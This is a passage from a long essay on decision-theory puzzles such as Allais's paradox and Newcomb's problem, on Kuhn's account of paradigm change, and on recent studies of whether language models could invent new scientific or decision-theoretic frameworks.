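Dropping an assumption can solve a puzzle and keep the old theory as a special case. In rank-dependent utility, one of the alternatives that Allais's paradox helped to motivate, the decider starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much:

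value = u(worst) + r(chance of at least the middle prize) × [u(middle) − u(worst)] + r(chance of the best prize) × [u(best) − u(middle)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less. Suppose the decider values prizes of 0, 100 and 500 million at 0, 1 and 2.

| Gamble | Value if r(p) = p | Value if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
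| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.02 |

In the last column, where r squares each chance, A scores higher than B and D scores higher than C, so the theory allows the pattern that expected utility forbids.

Planck's formula also gives the old result when x is small, and relativity agrees with Newton's mechanics at low speeds. In physics, the situation determines how much the new theory departs from the old one, and experiments determine the constants, such as the speed of light and the size of Planck's packets. But nothing comparable determines r, which represents how cautious the decider is. Two governments could accept the theory, agree on all the evidence and values, and still choose differently. The cautious rule that uses a range of probabilities fits the analogy somewhat better, because it turns into expected utility when the evidence in a given situation narrows the range to a single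 probability.

Einstein also got more out of dropping absolute simultaneity than decision theorists have got from dropping their assumptions. His two principles determined how one observer's times and lengths convert into another's, and they led to the equivalence of mass and energy. When decision theorists give up an axiom, they usually end up with a weaker theory that permits more options. Maximality doesn't require a ranking of all the options, and in hard cases it permits nearly all of them. The analogy would hold only if someone found principles that rule out more options once the bad assumption is dropped.

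Quantum theory is an awkward precedent for people who hope a new framework would remove uncertainty, because it succeeded with a permanent limit on prediction built in. It is also a poor model for deep uncertainty, because it gives exact probabilities. Someone betting on whether a photon will pass through a filter faces risk, as in roulette, which is the kind of uncertainty existing decision theory handles best.

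### Judgements as data

The most serious objection to the analogy is that experiments helped force physicists to accept the new theories, but no experiment could force people to accept a decision criterion. A criterion is normative, meaning it concerns how people ought to choose. If an experiment shows that most people violate expected utility, the theory may be wrong, or most people may be choosing badly.

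In physics, though, experiments created the problem but at first could not decide between Lorentz's theory and Einstein's. Janssen argues for Einstein's on the grounds that it leaves less to coincidence. A decision criterion could win support in a similar way if one simple idea explained why careful people choose A and D in Allais's problem, prefer known odds in Ellsberg's and won't pay a fortune to play the St Petersburg game.

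In this argument, people's judgements about cases are the data. The philosopher John Rawls described a method of this kind for ethics, called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, you start with judgements made under good conditions, for example when you are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain. You then look for principles that account for them, consider rival principles and the arguments for each, and revise both judgements and principles until they agree.

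Allais seems to have meant his paradox in roughly this spirit. Mongin shows that Allais was arguing about the "rational man", not the "real man", although most decision theorists since the late 1970s have treated the paradox as evidence about how people behave. Guala (2001), in *The logic of normative falsification*, likewise finds that a dispute over the meaning of rationality was crucial to the paradox's acceptance as a refutation. Mongin recommends reviving an approach that some of Allais's followers tried in the 1970s, in which experimenters record people's reasons as well as their choices, use the reasons to identify the rational subjects, and see which rule those subjects endorse. The difficulty is that the experimenters need some idea of rationality to identify the rational subjects.

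Judgements about gambles can be weak evidence against a theory because people may revise them on reflection, whereas Michelson and Morley's result stayed the same however long physicists thought about the ether. After the lunch, Savage reconsidered the gambles, decided that he had made an error, and switched from D to C, although he still felt drawn to his first answer. Allais thought Savage's original pair of choices was reasonable for a very prudent person, and a reason to reject the theory. Reflective equilibrium allows both responses, because it lets people revise either the judgement or the principle.

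Critics of the method add that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false. People's judgements may also depend on things they consider irrelevant. In a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' answers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders reply that people can take such findings into account when they revise their views. If two people still disagree, they can sensibly go back to the point where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there, though this doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

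Deep uncertainty makes matters worse, because people have few confident judgements about cases where the rules disagree. Rawls suggested setting aside judgements made with hesitation. Hardly anyone has a firm view on whether a government should launch geoengineering when the chance that the rains hold is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7, so following him would discard most of the evidence. One could instead start from cases where people are confident, find the principle that explains their judgements, and extend it to this case. But the cautious rule and the midpoint rule both fit many easy cases, so this may not settle which to use.

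### Kuhn and paradigm change

The best-known account of how such changes happen is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the physicist and historian Thomas Kuhn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he thought scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm. When a result doesn't fit, they ignore it or explain it away if they can. They lose confidence in the paradigm only when especially troublesome anomalies build up, and a revolution follows if a rival replaces it.

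Some of the history of decision theory fits this pattern. Savage explained away an anomaly as his own error. Many of his colleagues at first regarded Allais's paradox as a curiosity, and it took about 25 years to become central. But the pattern is a better fit for the study of how people choose than for the study of how they ought to choose. Economists who wanted to predict behaviour developed alternatives to expected utility, but many of them still kept expected utility as the standard of rationality.

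Kuhn also described fields that have no paradigm yet, in which competing schools spend much of their energy arguing about fundamentals. The dispute over deep uncertainty resembles this more than it resembles physics in 1900. Such a field reaches agreement when one school solves the shared problems so impressively that the others join it. That could happen in decision theory, though perhaps not quickly. According to the HET Website's *Bernoulli and the St. Petersburg Paradox*, only a handful of economists took up Bernoulli's expected utility before John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived it in the 1940s, two centuries after he proposed it.

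His account may be most useful for explaining how a good criterion could look wrong at first. Many people in the 17th century objected that Newton's gravity acted at a distance without any mechanism. Once they accepted his theory, they stopped demanding a mechanism, and Coulomb's law of electrical attraction gained support from its similarity to Newton's equation. Decision theorists might similarly conclude that they never needed a requirement such as column duplication.

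On Kuhn's account, there is no clear rule for choosing between new paradigms, and the evidence doesn't rationally compel anyone to choose one over another. Scientists agree that a theory should be accurate, consistent, broad, simple and fruitful, but they can disagree about how to weigh these qualities. Accuracy is especially hard to apply as a criterion, since people disagree about what a theory should be accurate about. Kuhn also denied that later theories are closer to the truth. He rejected the usual view that Newton's theory is a special case of Einstein's, because he thought "mass" meant something different in each.

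Many philosophers reject these parts of Kuhn's view, and one can accept his description of anomalies and crises without them. But someone who cites him to show that decision theory is due for a revolution should not assume that the result would be clearly right. If the standards for judging a decision criterion changed along with the criterion, widespread agreement on the new criterion would be weaker evidence that it was correct.

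### The revolutions people remember

Relativity and quantum mechanics are famous because they worked, so they are a misleading sample of attempts to replace a framework. Klein notes in *Abgesang on Kuhn's "Revolutions"* that in 1773 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier claimed his research would start a revolution in chemistry. People still quote this claim because he was right. Many other scientists have presumably made similar claims and been forgotten.

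Simple, attractive ideas can also fail. Djajadikerta gives the example of J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" atom, a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it. It was simple and matched what physicists knew, but it soon proved wrong. Charles Darwin, whose theory of natural selection succeeded, also wrongly proposed that every cell in the body sheds tiny particles that carry its traits to the next generation.

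Estimating the chance of a revolution in decision theory requires knowing how often stubborn puzzles lead to one. Suppose, as an invented example, that of 100 such puzzles, 60 were solved by ordinary work, 35 remained unsolved or turned out to have no solution, and 5 led to a new framework. Anyone who had read only about those 5 would badly overestimate the chance of a revolution.

It can also be hard to tell in advance which kind of puzzle one faces. By the 1830s astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unknown planet could be responsible, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later tried the same explanation for a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers looked for a planet called Vulcan. There was no such planet, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with general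 relativity, his new theory of gravity.

Allais's problem could be like either orbit. A defender of expected utility can say that the table omits regret. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain 100 million, so her outcome is worse than simply winning nothing. Suppose that 0, 100 and 500 million are worth 0, 1 and 1.2 to her. She then prefers D to C, and she also prefers A to B if regret makes ticket 1 under B worth less than −1. On this view, her choices fit expected utility once the table includes regret, much as Uranus's orbit fitted Newton's theory once astronomers included Neptune.

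If defenders of the theory may count feelings as part of the outcomes, they can make almost any choice fit it. Astronomers could search for Vulcan and fail to find it, but measuring how much regret people feel would not settle whether a rational decider should take it into account.

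## Whether current machine learning can produce a new framework

How a machine learns partly determines whether it could replace a framework, as Einstein did, or would only propose additions to the existing one, such as the planet Vulcan. Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model works through trillions of words of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of one. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, its error is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%. Pretraining adjusts the model to minimize its average error.

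In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Developers like to use tasks with a verifier, a procedure that scores an answer as right or wrong without relying on opinion, such as a program that checks proofs. One common method compares several attempts at the same task:

advantage of an attempt = (its score − the average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the scores

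Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts at a proof succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, the success has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, each has an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from them.

Neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning rewards a new framework for being new. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity would have been a poor prediction of what physicists were about to write. It also would not have scored higher on ordinary mechanics problems, because relativity gives almost the same answers as Newton at low speeds. A model could still produce a new framework by combining ideas in an unusual way, and reinforcement learning would then strengthen it if it solved scored problems that the old framework could not.

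Training a model to avoid false claims may also make discoveries less likely. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) treats a discovery as a true statement that the model has not seen. Between what the model has read and the vast number of plain falsehoods is a frontier of conjectures. Each conjecture has a probability of being true, given the data, between some lower limit α and some upper limit β. It follows that, on average:

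α/(1 − α) ≤ true conjectures ÷ false conjectures ≤ β/(1 − β)

If the limits are 5% and 20%, the model will make between 4 and 19 false conjectures for every true one. A developer who stops it from making conjectures loses the true ones as well. This is a smaller problem in mathematics, where a proof checker can throw out the failures.

### Zahavy's argument about the missing leap

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models cannot invent the assumptions of a new theory. Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, and he uses a distinction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce between three kinds of inference:

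- Deduction applies a rule to a case. If crops fail whenever the monsoon is weak, and the monsoon is weak, then the crops will fail.
- Induction infers the rule from many cases, such as a century of monsoons and harvests.
- Abduction starts from a surprising result and comes up with something that would explain it, which may be a new rule.

Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that neither would have produced general relativity.

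Learning by induction requires prediction errors, and Newton's theory of gravity made almost none. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. Mercury's orbit drifted from the prediction by only about 43 arcseconds a century, which would take some 8,400 years to add up to one degree. Zahavy argues that a system trained to reduce its prediction error would have gained almost nothing by rethinking space and time. It might well have added Vulcan, a hypothetical planet, to explain Mercury's drift instead, because curved geometry makes the theory more complicated at first and simpler only later.

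Deduction cannot supply the assumptions either, because it starts from them. Zahavy concedes that a language model could do much of the remaining work. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Zahavy thinks a current system could in theory find and remove an error like that, which delayed the theory by two years, and could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915.

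Zahavy thinks a language model could not take the step Einstein took in 1907. Einstein realised that someone falling off a roof would not feel gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, who would see objects drop to the floor exactly as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region. On Zahavy's account, Einstein reached this conclusion by imagining physical sensations, and a language model has only words to work with.

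Zahavy's own account of the history weakens the claim that nothing pointed to general relativity. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at a distance, which conflicted with the field theory of electromagnetism, and this conflict bothered Einstein. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could plausibly spot such contradictions by searching the literature. A developer therefore need not rely only on prediction error, and could also reward a system for finding and removing conflicts between accepted principles.

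Textbooks already describe many of these conflicts in decision theory, such as the problem Allais's gambles pose for expected utility. A model would still need to decide which assumption to replace and what to replace it with, and Zahavy thinks this step is missing.

This step probably does not require imagined sensations. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that such sensations may be sufficient for the step but do not seem necessary in every case. It cites an argument by Farmer that people can sometimes make the step by recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, which a system could presumably do by comparing equations. The history of quantum mechanics supports this view, since Werner Heisenberg made progress in 1925 when he stopped trying to picture an electron's orbit and worked with quantities that physicists could measure.

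The same reply also gives evidence for Zahavy's view. Sun and Saparov (2025) built artificial worlds in which a model had to find the simplest correct explanation of some observations. Models did reasonably well in simple worlds but much worse in more complex ones.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests a smaller part of the leap, whether a model can abandon its usual answer. It used 14 models and 259 problems from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Without added constraints, three commercial models gave the usual answer in 106 of 108 trials. When constraints ruled that answer out, they gave a correct alternative in 159 of 162. These models can therefore depart from the most familiar answer, but the researchers supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which constraints a theory of gravity should satisfy.

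### Wolf on asking questions

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, argues that current AI models are good at answering questions and bad at asking them. He was responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had suggested that AI could fit the discoveries of the 21st century into five to ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" if current trends continued.

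He says he was an excellent student who could predict what would be in the exam, but became a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks AI developers are building the same kind of student. Their hardest tests consist of questions with definite answers that somebody already knows. Copernicus, by contrast, had to propose that the Earth moves round the Sun when nearly everything he had read contradicted this.

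In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players with the help of a move that no expert had expected. Wolf anticipates this as an objection and replies that the move still solved a problem defined by the rules of Go. The equivalent of Einstein's achievement, he argues, would be inventing a game as good as Go. This is close to the difference between applying a criterion better and finding a better one, since AlphaGo's standard of success was fixed before it played its first game.

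Some of his evidence is weak. He mentions that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for the polytechnic in Zurich, but Einstein was 16, about two years younger than most candidates, and did well in mathematics and physics. More importantly, a few examples of geniuses who struggled at school show little unless one also counts the people who struggled and discovered nothing, and the good students who discovered a lot.

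Generating questions is also easy for a machine, but telling which ones are worth pursuing is hard. Graffiti, a program from the 1980s, produced new conjectures in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. A language model could list every assumption in a decision theory textbook and turn each into a question about what would happen if it were false.

A machine that is poor at choosing which questions to explore might make up for it by exploring many more of them. Suppose that one question in 10,000 leads to a good result and that each takes a week to explore. One researcher would need about 190 years to explore them all, while a thousand AI agents would need ten weeks. This works only if someone can recognise the good result, which is much easier for a proof than for a rule for making decisions.

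Wolf does not claim that the problem is permanent, and he wants developers to reward models for challenging their training data and for making bold proposals from small hints. If assistants are agreeable mostly because of how companies train them, different training could make them less so, although a model that disagreed with everything would be no better at research.

### Felin and Holweg on flight

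In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg reject the view that AI will replace human decision-makers under uncertainty, because they think AI's beliefs can only follow its data, which they call data–belief symmetry. New knowledge, in their view, requires data–belief asymmetry, in which someone holds a belief that goes beyond the existing evidence, or even against it, and then looks for new evidence.

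The main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that a flying machine was impossible. He noted that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, that ostriches and emus could not fly, and that the largest birds that could, such as turkeys and bustards, had trouble getting off the ground. The astronomer Simon Newcomb added in 1901 that even the condor, much lighter than a man, reportedly found it difficult to fly after a heavy meal. Centuries of human attempts to fly had also failed. Anyone who matched their beliefs to this evidence would have concluded that people would not fly, but the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

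Felin and Holweg say the Wright brothers succeeded because they had a theory of the problem. They divided it into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew what data to collect. In 1901 the brothers built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes. They could not have learned the same things from data about the weight of birds, however much they had.

Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything published up to then. It would reject Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, because far more of its texts supported the opposite view. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, which was popular with educated readers. They argue that a language model can judge whether a claim is true only by how often the claim appears in its training text.

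But most educated people in 1633, the year the Inquisition convicted Galileo, would have rejected his claim too. The example compares a machine's typical answer with a very unusual person's best idea. A language model's answer also depends on the prompt, not only on how common a view is. A model given Galileo's observations and asked which theory explained them better would not have to repeat the majority opinion. Felin and Holweg were writing in 2024, before reinforcement learning on scored tasks had become such a large part of training. They say that they are describing AI as it was then, and that later systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they have in mind.

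The flight example is also less of a problem for evidence-based belief than they suggest. LeConte's evidence from birds only concerned animals that fly by muscle power. Engines were becoming lighter, and the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before he died in 1896. A careful reasoner with all this evidence could have been much more optimistic than LeConte.

People can have good reason to pursue contrarian research even if they believe it will probably fail. Suppose an investor in 1900 thought that a serious attempt at flight had only a 2% chance of success. If the attempt cost $1,000 and success was worth $1 million, its expected value was $20,000, and she should have paid for it. An AI system could make the same calculation, but somebody, or some program, would still need to propose the attempt and notice that steering was one of the problems. Felin and Holweg are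 more convincing about the need for such proposals, and for experiments, than about the need for contrarian belief. An AI system could build a wind tunnel if it controlled a laboratory, but not if it only answered questions.

### What AI has found so far

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. AI has contributed to the first two. AlphaFold's predictions of how proteins fold count as new solutions, and a formula for the concentration of dark matter, found by a program that searches through equations, counts as a new law. The paper gives human examples of new frameworks, such as calculus, but only a question mark for AI.

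Shalyt and colleagues also argue that AI is developing in the reverse order to physics. People first predicted eclipses, then found laws like Kepler's, and later developed theories based on principles. Early AI systems looked for explicit equations, while the most prominent recent ones, such as the weather model GraphCast, predict very accurately without providing any. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this to what people have chosen to build. If they are right, the question mark is weaker evidence about what machine learning can do than it seems, because many of the best-known systems were never meant to find a framework.

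A program can contribute to a new concept without stating it. In 2016 the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues described Melvin, a program that combined mirrors, crystals and other optical parts in simulated experiments and looked for ones that would produce a particular quantum state. It found designs that the physicists had not been able to find. The physicists had chosen the target state, so Melvin had solved a problem they posed. But when they studied its designs, they noticed a new way to entangle photons, by making the paths of photons from different sources coincide. They published this as a general technique in 2017 and credited the program with leading them to it.

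The Ramanujan Machine, a project to generate conjectures automatically, produced large numbers of formulas for constants such as π. Its researchers found that a structure they call a conservative matrix field connected many of these formulas. Shalyt and colleagues classify this structure as a new framework.

A new decision criterion could arise this way if a person noticed a principle behind a machine's answers to small decision problems. But Melvin could check whether each design produced the right state, and the physicists could check the general technique the same way.

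AI systems have also solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for problem 728, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified it. The mathematician Terence Tao described the AI's work as more or less autonomous. But people first had to interpret Erdős's loosely worded problem, and they later found similar results by similar methods in older papers. The systems answered a question that Erdős had already posed, without introducing a new concept. Zahavy treats Aristotle's solutions to open questions as examples of deduction.

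Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that its ideas are new. A solution to an old problem can contain a new framework. Around 1830, Évariste Galois worked out which polynomial equations can be solved using only arithmetic and roots, and his answer used what mathematicians now call groups, which became central to modern algebra. A machine's solution to a problem posed by a person could likewise contain a new concept. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that none of Peirce's three kinds of inference can explain by itself where new mathematics comes from. If so, classifying a system's work as deduction does not show that it contains nothing new.

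*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls Zahavy's limit debatable outside mathematics because Co-Scientist, a Google system, has generated hypotheses with predictions that laboratories later confirmed. These predictions were selected, so the successes don't show how many of the system's hypotheses were wrong. A correct hypothesis also may not involve a new framework, since most scientific hypotheses use existing concepts.

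### Testing models on discoveries they have not read about

A language model that has read about relativity can explain how Einstein found it, but a good student can too, and this doesn't show that either could produce a new framework. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how much familiarity with the material matters. A model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) was given pairs of rival explanations and asked to identify the reinterpretation, which in the case of Einstein's theory and Lorentz's ether theory would be Einstein's. In some trials the explanations had their usual names. In others the researchers replaced every name, and either kept or removed the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. Guessing would be right half the time.

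| Episode | Usual names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Without the names, the model did no better than guessing overall. Relativity was the exception because its best-known formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The names also helped in the invented episodes, so they may give clues even when there is no history to remember. The test covered only five episodes and one fairly small model, but the same problem is likely to arise when someone asks a current model to "rediscover" relativity.

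*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to forget what happened after a certain date, such as 1905, does not reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. Wolf suggested testing models on a discovery too recent for them to know about. Another approach is to train a model only on old text. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on everything up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

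In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one of the largest of these historical models, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They want to find out whether such a model can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines, but they report results only for easier tests.

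In one of these, they showed historical models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. All the correct answers were single-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of inverse operations in a model that had not been trained on text about digital computers, but it is far short of inventing a theory of computation.

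Later knowledge also leaks into historical models. Talkie's answers include facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War, probably because some documents had the wrong date or a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to help train it for conversation, which they say inevitably affects its behaviour. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking historical models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model correctly recalls an event from after its cut-off date, later information must have leaked into its training. But a leaked idea would be harder to detect than a leaked event, and one modern footnote about curved space could spoil a test on general relativity.

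A historical model's failure would be hard to interpret too, because so little old text exists. *GPT-1905*, a model whose training text ends just before Einstein's 1905 papers, was trained on about 40 billion tokens. Felin and Holweg put the figure for the largest models of early 2024 at 13 trillion, more than 300 times as many. Scanning also makes old text less useful for training. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on old books transcribed by conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

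A defender of language models could therefore blame any failure on the shortage of data. But 40 billion tokens is roughly a thousand times the number of words a child hears in its first five years, which Felin and Holweg estimate at about 36.5 million, and Einstein did not need trillions of words. If a model trained on everything he could have read still fell far short, that would be evidence that current methods learn much less from text than people do, even if more text would have been enough.

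Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by removing specific knowledge from a modern model. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposed removing a result, along with anything that would reveal it, and testing whether the model could derive it again. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 20 well-known algorithms. They trained three models to stop producing information about an algorithm, then gave them programming problems that required it. The models could run their code and received feedback on failed attempts. Each had 128 attempts per algorithm at each hint level.

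Without hints, the models together recovered only 11 of the 20 algorithms. They did better on the simpler ones, with success rates of 56%, 9% and 88% for Dijkstra's method of finding the shortest route through a network. Even with a general hint, they never found Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies large grids of numbers faster by replacing eight multiplications with seven. Two of the three models could write it when given a step-by-step description, which suggests that the models still had the programming skill but lacked the idea. With feedback, the models worked on problems for longer and succeeded more often, but they found no algorithms that they could not find without it.

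Zhao and colleagues treat these rates as an approximate upper limit, because the models may not have forgotten everything. The problems also specified how fast the algorithm had to be, which indicated that a good solution existed. The original inventors did not have this information. However, the models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and much larger ones might do better. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence about small models but weak evidence about the best current systems.

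A more realistic test would let the model request experiments. A team of experts could supply any data that scientists of the period had or could have obtained, and refuse all other requests. This would answer part of Felin and Holweg's objection, because the model would have to decide what to look for. The experts would have to be careful, since a refusal could itself be a clue.

### World models and automated research

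Zahavy thinks the way forward is to give AI systems a world model, a simulation they can use to predict the results of their actions. He distinguishes programs that only generate video, such as Google's Veo, from those like Genie, in which an agent can act and see what happens. Veo shows an apple falling because unsupported objects usually fall in the videos it learned from. An agent in something like Genie could in principle cut a lift's cable and observe what happened inside. *Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes connecting such a simulator to a language model, which would use it at a few points in its reasoning, much as models already use calculators and search engines.

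A world model may still not be enough to produce a new framework. Zahavy himself cites Vafa and colleagues (2025), who found that models can fit their data well while missing the structure behind it. Even with a perfect simulator, an agent would see objects fall the same way in a lift on Earth and in an accelerating box in space. Einstein's contribution was to treat this resemblance as a law of nature instead of a coincidence, and the simulation alone does not supply that step.

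Other researchers are trying to automate the whole research process. Sakana's AI Scientist carries out the steps of a scientific project, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the ones that score best. Zahavy objects that the AI Scientist only recombines existing concepts and that AlphaEvolve needs a score to improve. The objection about recombination is not decisive, since Einstein also built on Lorentz's mathematics and Poincaré's remarks about time. The need for a score is a more serious obstacle to producing a new framework. Shalyt and colleagues want systems that choose questions, look for principles such as symmetry, and persist with risky hypotheses long enough to test them.

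The two sides make different predictions. Amodei expects a century of discoveries in the few years after sufficiently powerful AI arrives. Wolf expected AI to produce remarkably elegant proofs soon, but no scientific revolutions unless developers changed what they reward. Shalyt and colleagues expect that, if the present trend continues, AI will become extraordinarily good at prediction but may struggle to produce a serious rival to current fundamental theories. On Zahavy's view, a model trained only on text from before 1912 should fail to reach general relativity, however large it is, while one with a suitable simulator might succeed. His view would be refuted if a text-only model succeeded with no later text in its training data. It would be strongly supported if text-only models kept failing and those with simulators succeeded.

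It is less clear what his view predicts for decision theory. Zahavy says that the simulation has to suit the subject, and that in mathematics it would explore formal systems instead of physical space. For decisions, an agent could live through a million simulated versions of the geoengineering choice, following the cautious rule in half and the midpoint rule in the other half. It would learn a lot about the results of each rule. But to judge which rule did better, it would have to choose whether to compare the average results, the worst results or something else, and the two rules differ on that choice.

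## Training and checking a decision criterion without an answer key

To train a model to find a better decision criterion, a developer would have to choose a reward, and the model would tend to learn whichever criterion that reward contained. In the narrowed geoengineering problem, launching has an expected value between 36 and 52, while waiting has an expected value of 40. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at this problem and recommends each option four times. If the developer scores a recommendation by its lowest expected value, waiting scores 40 and launching scores 36, so each recommendation to wait has an advantage of 1 and each recommendation to launch has an advantage of −1. If she scores it by the midpoint, launching scores 44 and waiting still scores 40, so the advantages swap.

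A decision criterion has no verifier like those for chess and mathematical proofs. Simulating a million decisions would not supply one, because the developer would still have to choose how to weigh the good results against the bad. Even taking the average assumes the expected-value criterion.

She can't easily rely on imitation either. Pilditch observes that hard real-world problems lack both clear reward signals and ready demonstrations of people solving them well. He also describes a possible case in which government analysts use language models for geopolitical forecasts. Because feedback is so poor, few errors come to light, trust grows, and the department stops paying for slower forecasts made by people. If the same thing happened with a decision criterion, the department would lose the people best able to question it.

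### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows how people can agree on all the facts of a decision and still disagree about the criterion for making it. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

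Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. The average winnings are:

opaque box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

Evidential decision theory recommends the option that would be the best news about what you will get, so it favours taking one box. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice causes. The boxes' contents are already fixed, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever they are, so causal decision theory favours taking both.

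Running the problem on a computer would not settle this, because the two sides agree about the winnings but disagree about whether average winnings are the right score. The one-boxers would end up much richer, and their supporters would say that a good criterion should achieve this. A causal decision theorist would answer that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to leave money behind, and that every two-boxer got $1,000 more than she would have by taking only the opaque box.

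*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes many decision theorists for having strong opinions about which theory is best for Newcomb's problem without specifying an objective measure of performance. It proposes measuring each theory by the expected utility it produces under a particular causal model of the problem. This makes the comparison precise, but a theorist who rejects the measure has no reason to accept the ranking.

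Researchers have tested language models in some detail on Newcomb's problem, where the dispute is over which decision criterion to use. The problem does not involve deep uncertainty, since the chooser knows everything relevant except what is in the box.

### How AI does on decision theory

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 capability questions, which have objectively correct answers, and 130 attitude questions, which don't. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both. One capability question is whether Alice, who is about to play a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, should buy and wear a sleep mask. The mask could matter because what she sees might affect what she chooses, and therefore what the predictor expects. One attitude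 question is whether you should cooperate with an exact copy of yourself in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Models now answer nearly all of the capability questions correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 98%, while guessing would score about 40%. A model with this score can work out what each theory implies in unfamiliar situations about as well as the specialists who wrote the questions. The score does not show that the model can tell which theory is right, because the researchers had to leave that question out to have answers they could score.

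Models increasingly agree on the attitude questions. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that the 2024 study found more capable models were more likely to take one box. In the post's own informal test of seven leading models in early 2026, all seven took one box, though small changes in wording altered how confident they were.

The author also asked what the models would do if the million were replaced by $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box now wins about $991 on average and taking both wins about $1,010. Taking one box wins more on average only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Grok did the same calculation as DeepSeek but still took one box. So the models that agreed on the original problem apparently didn't all follow the same rule.

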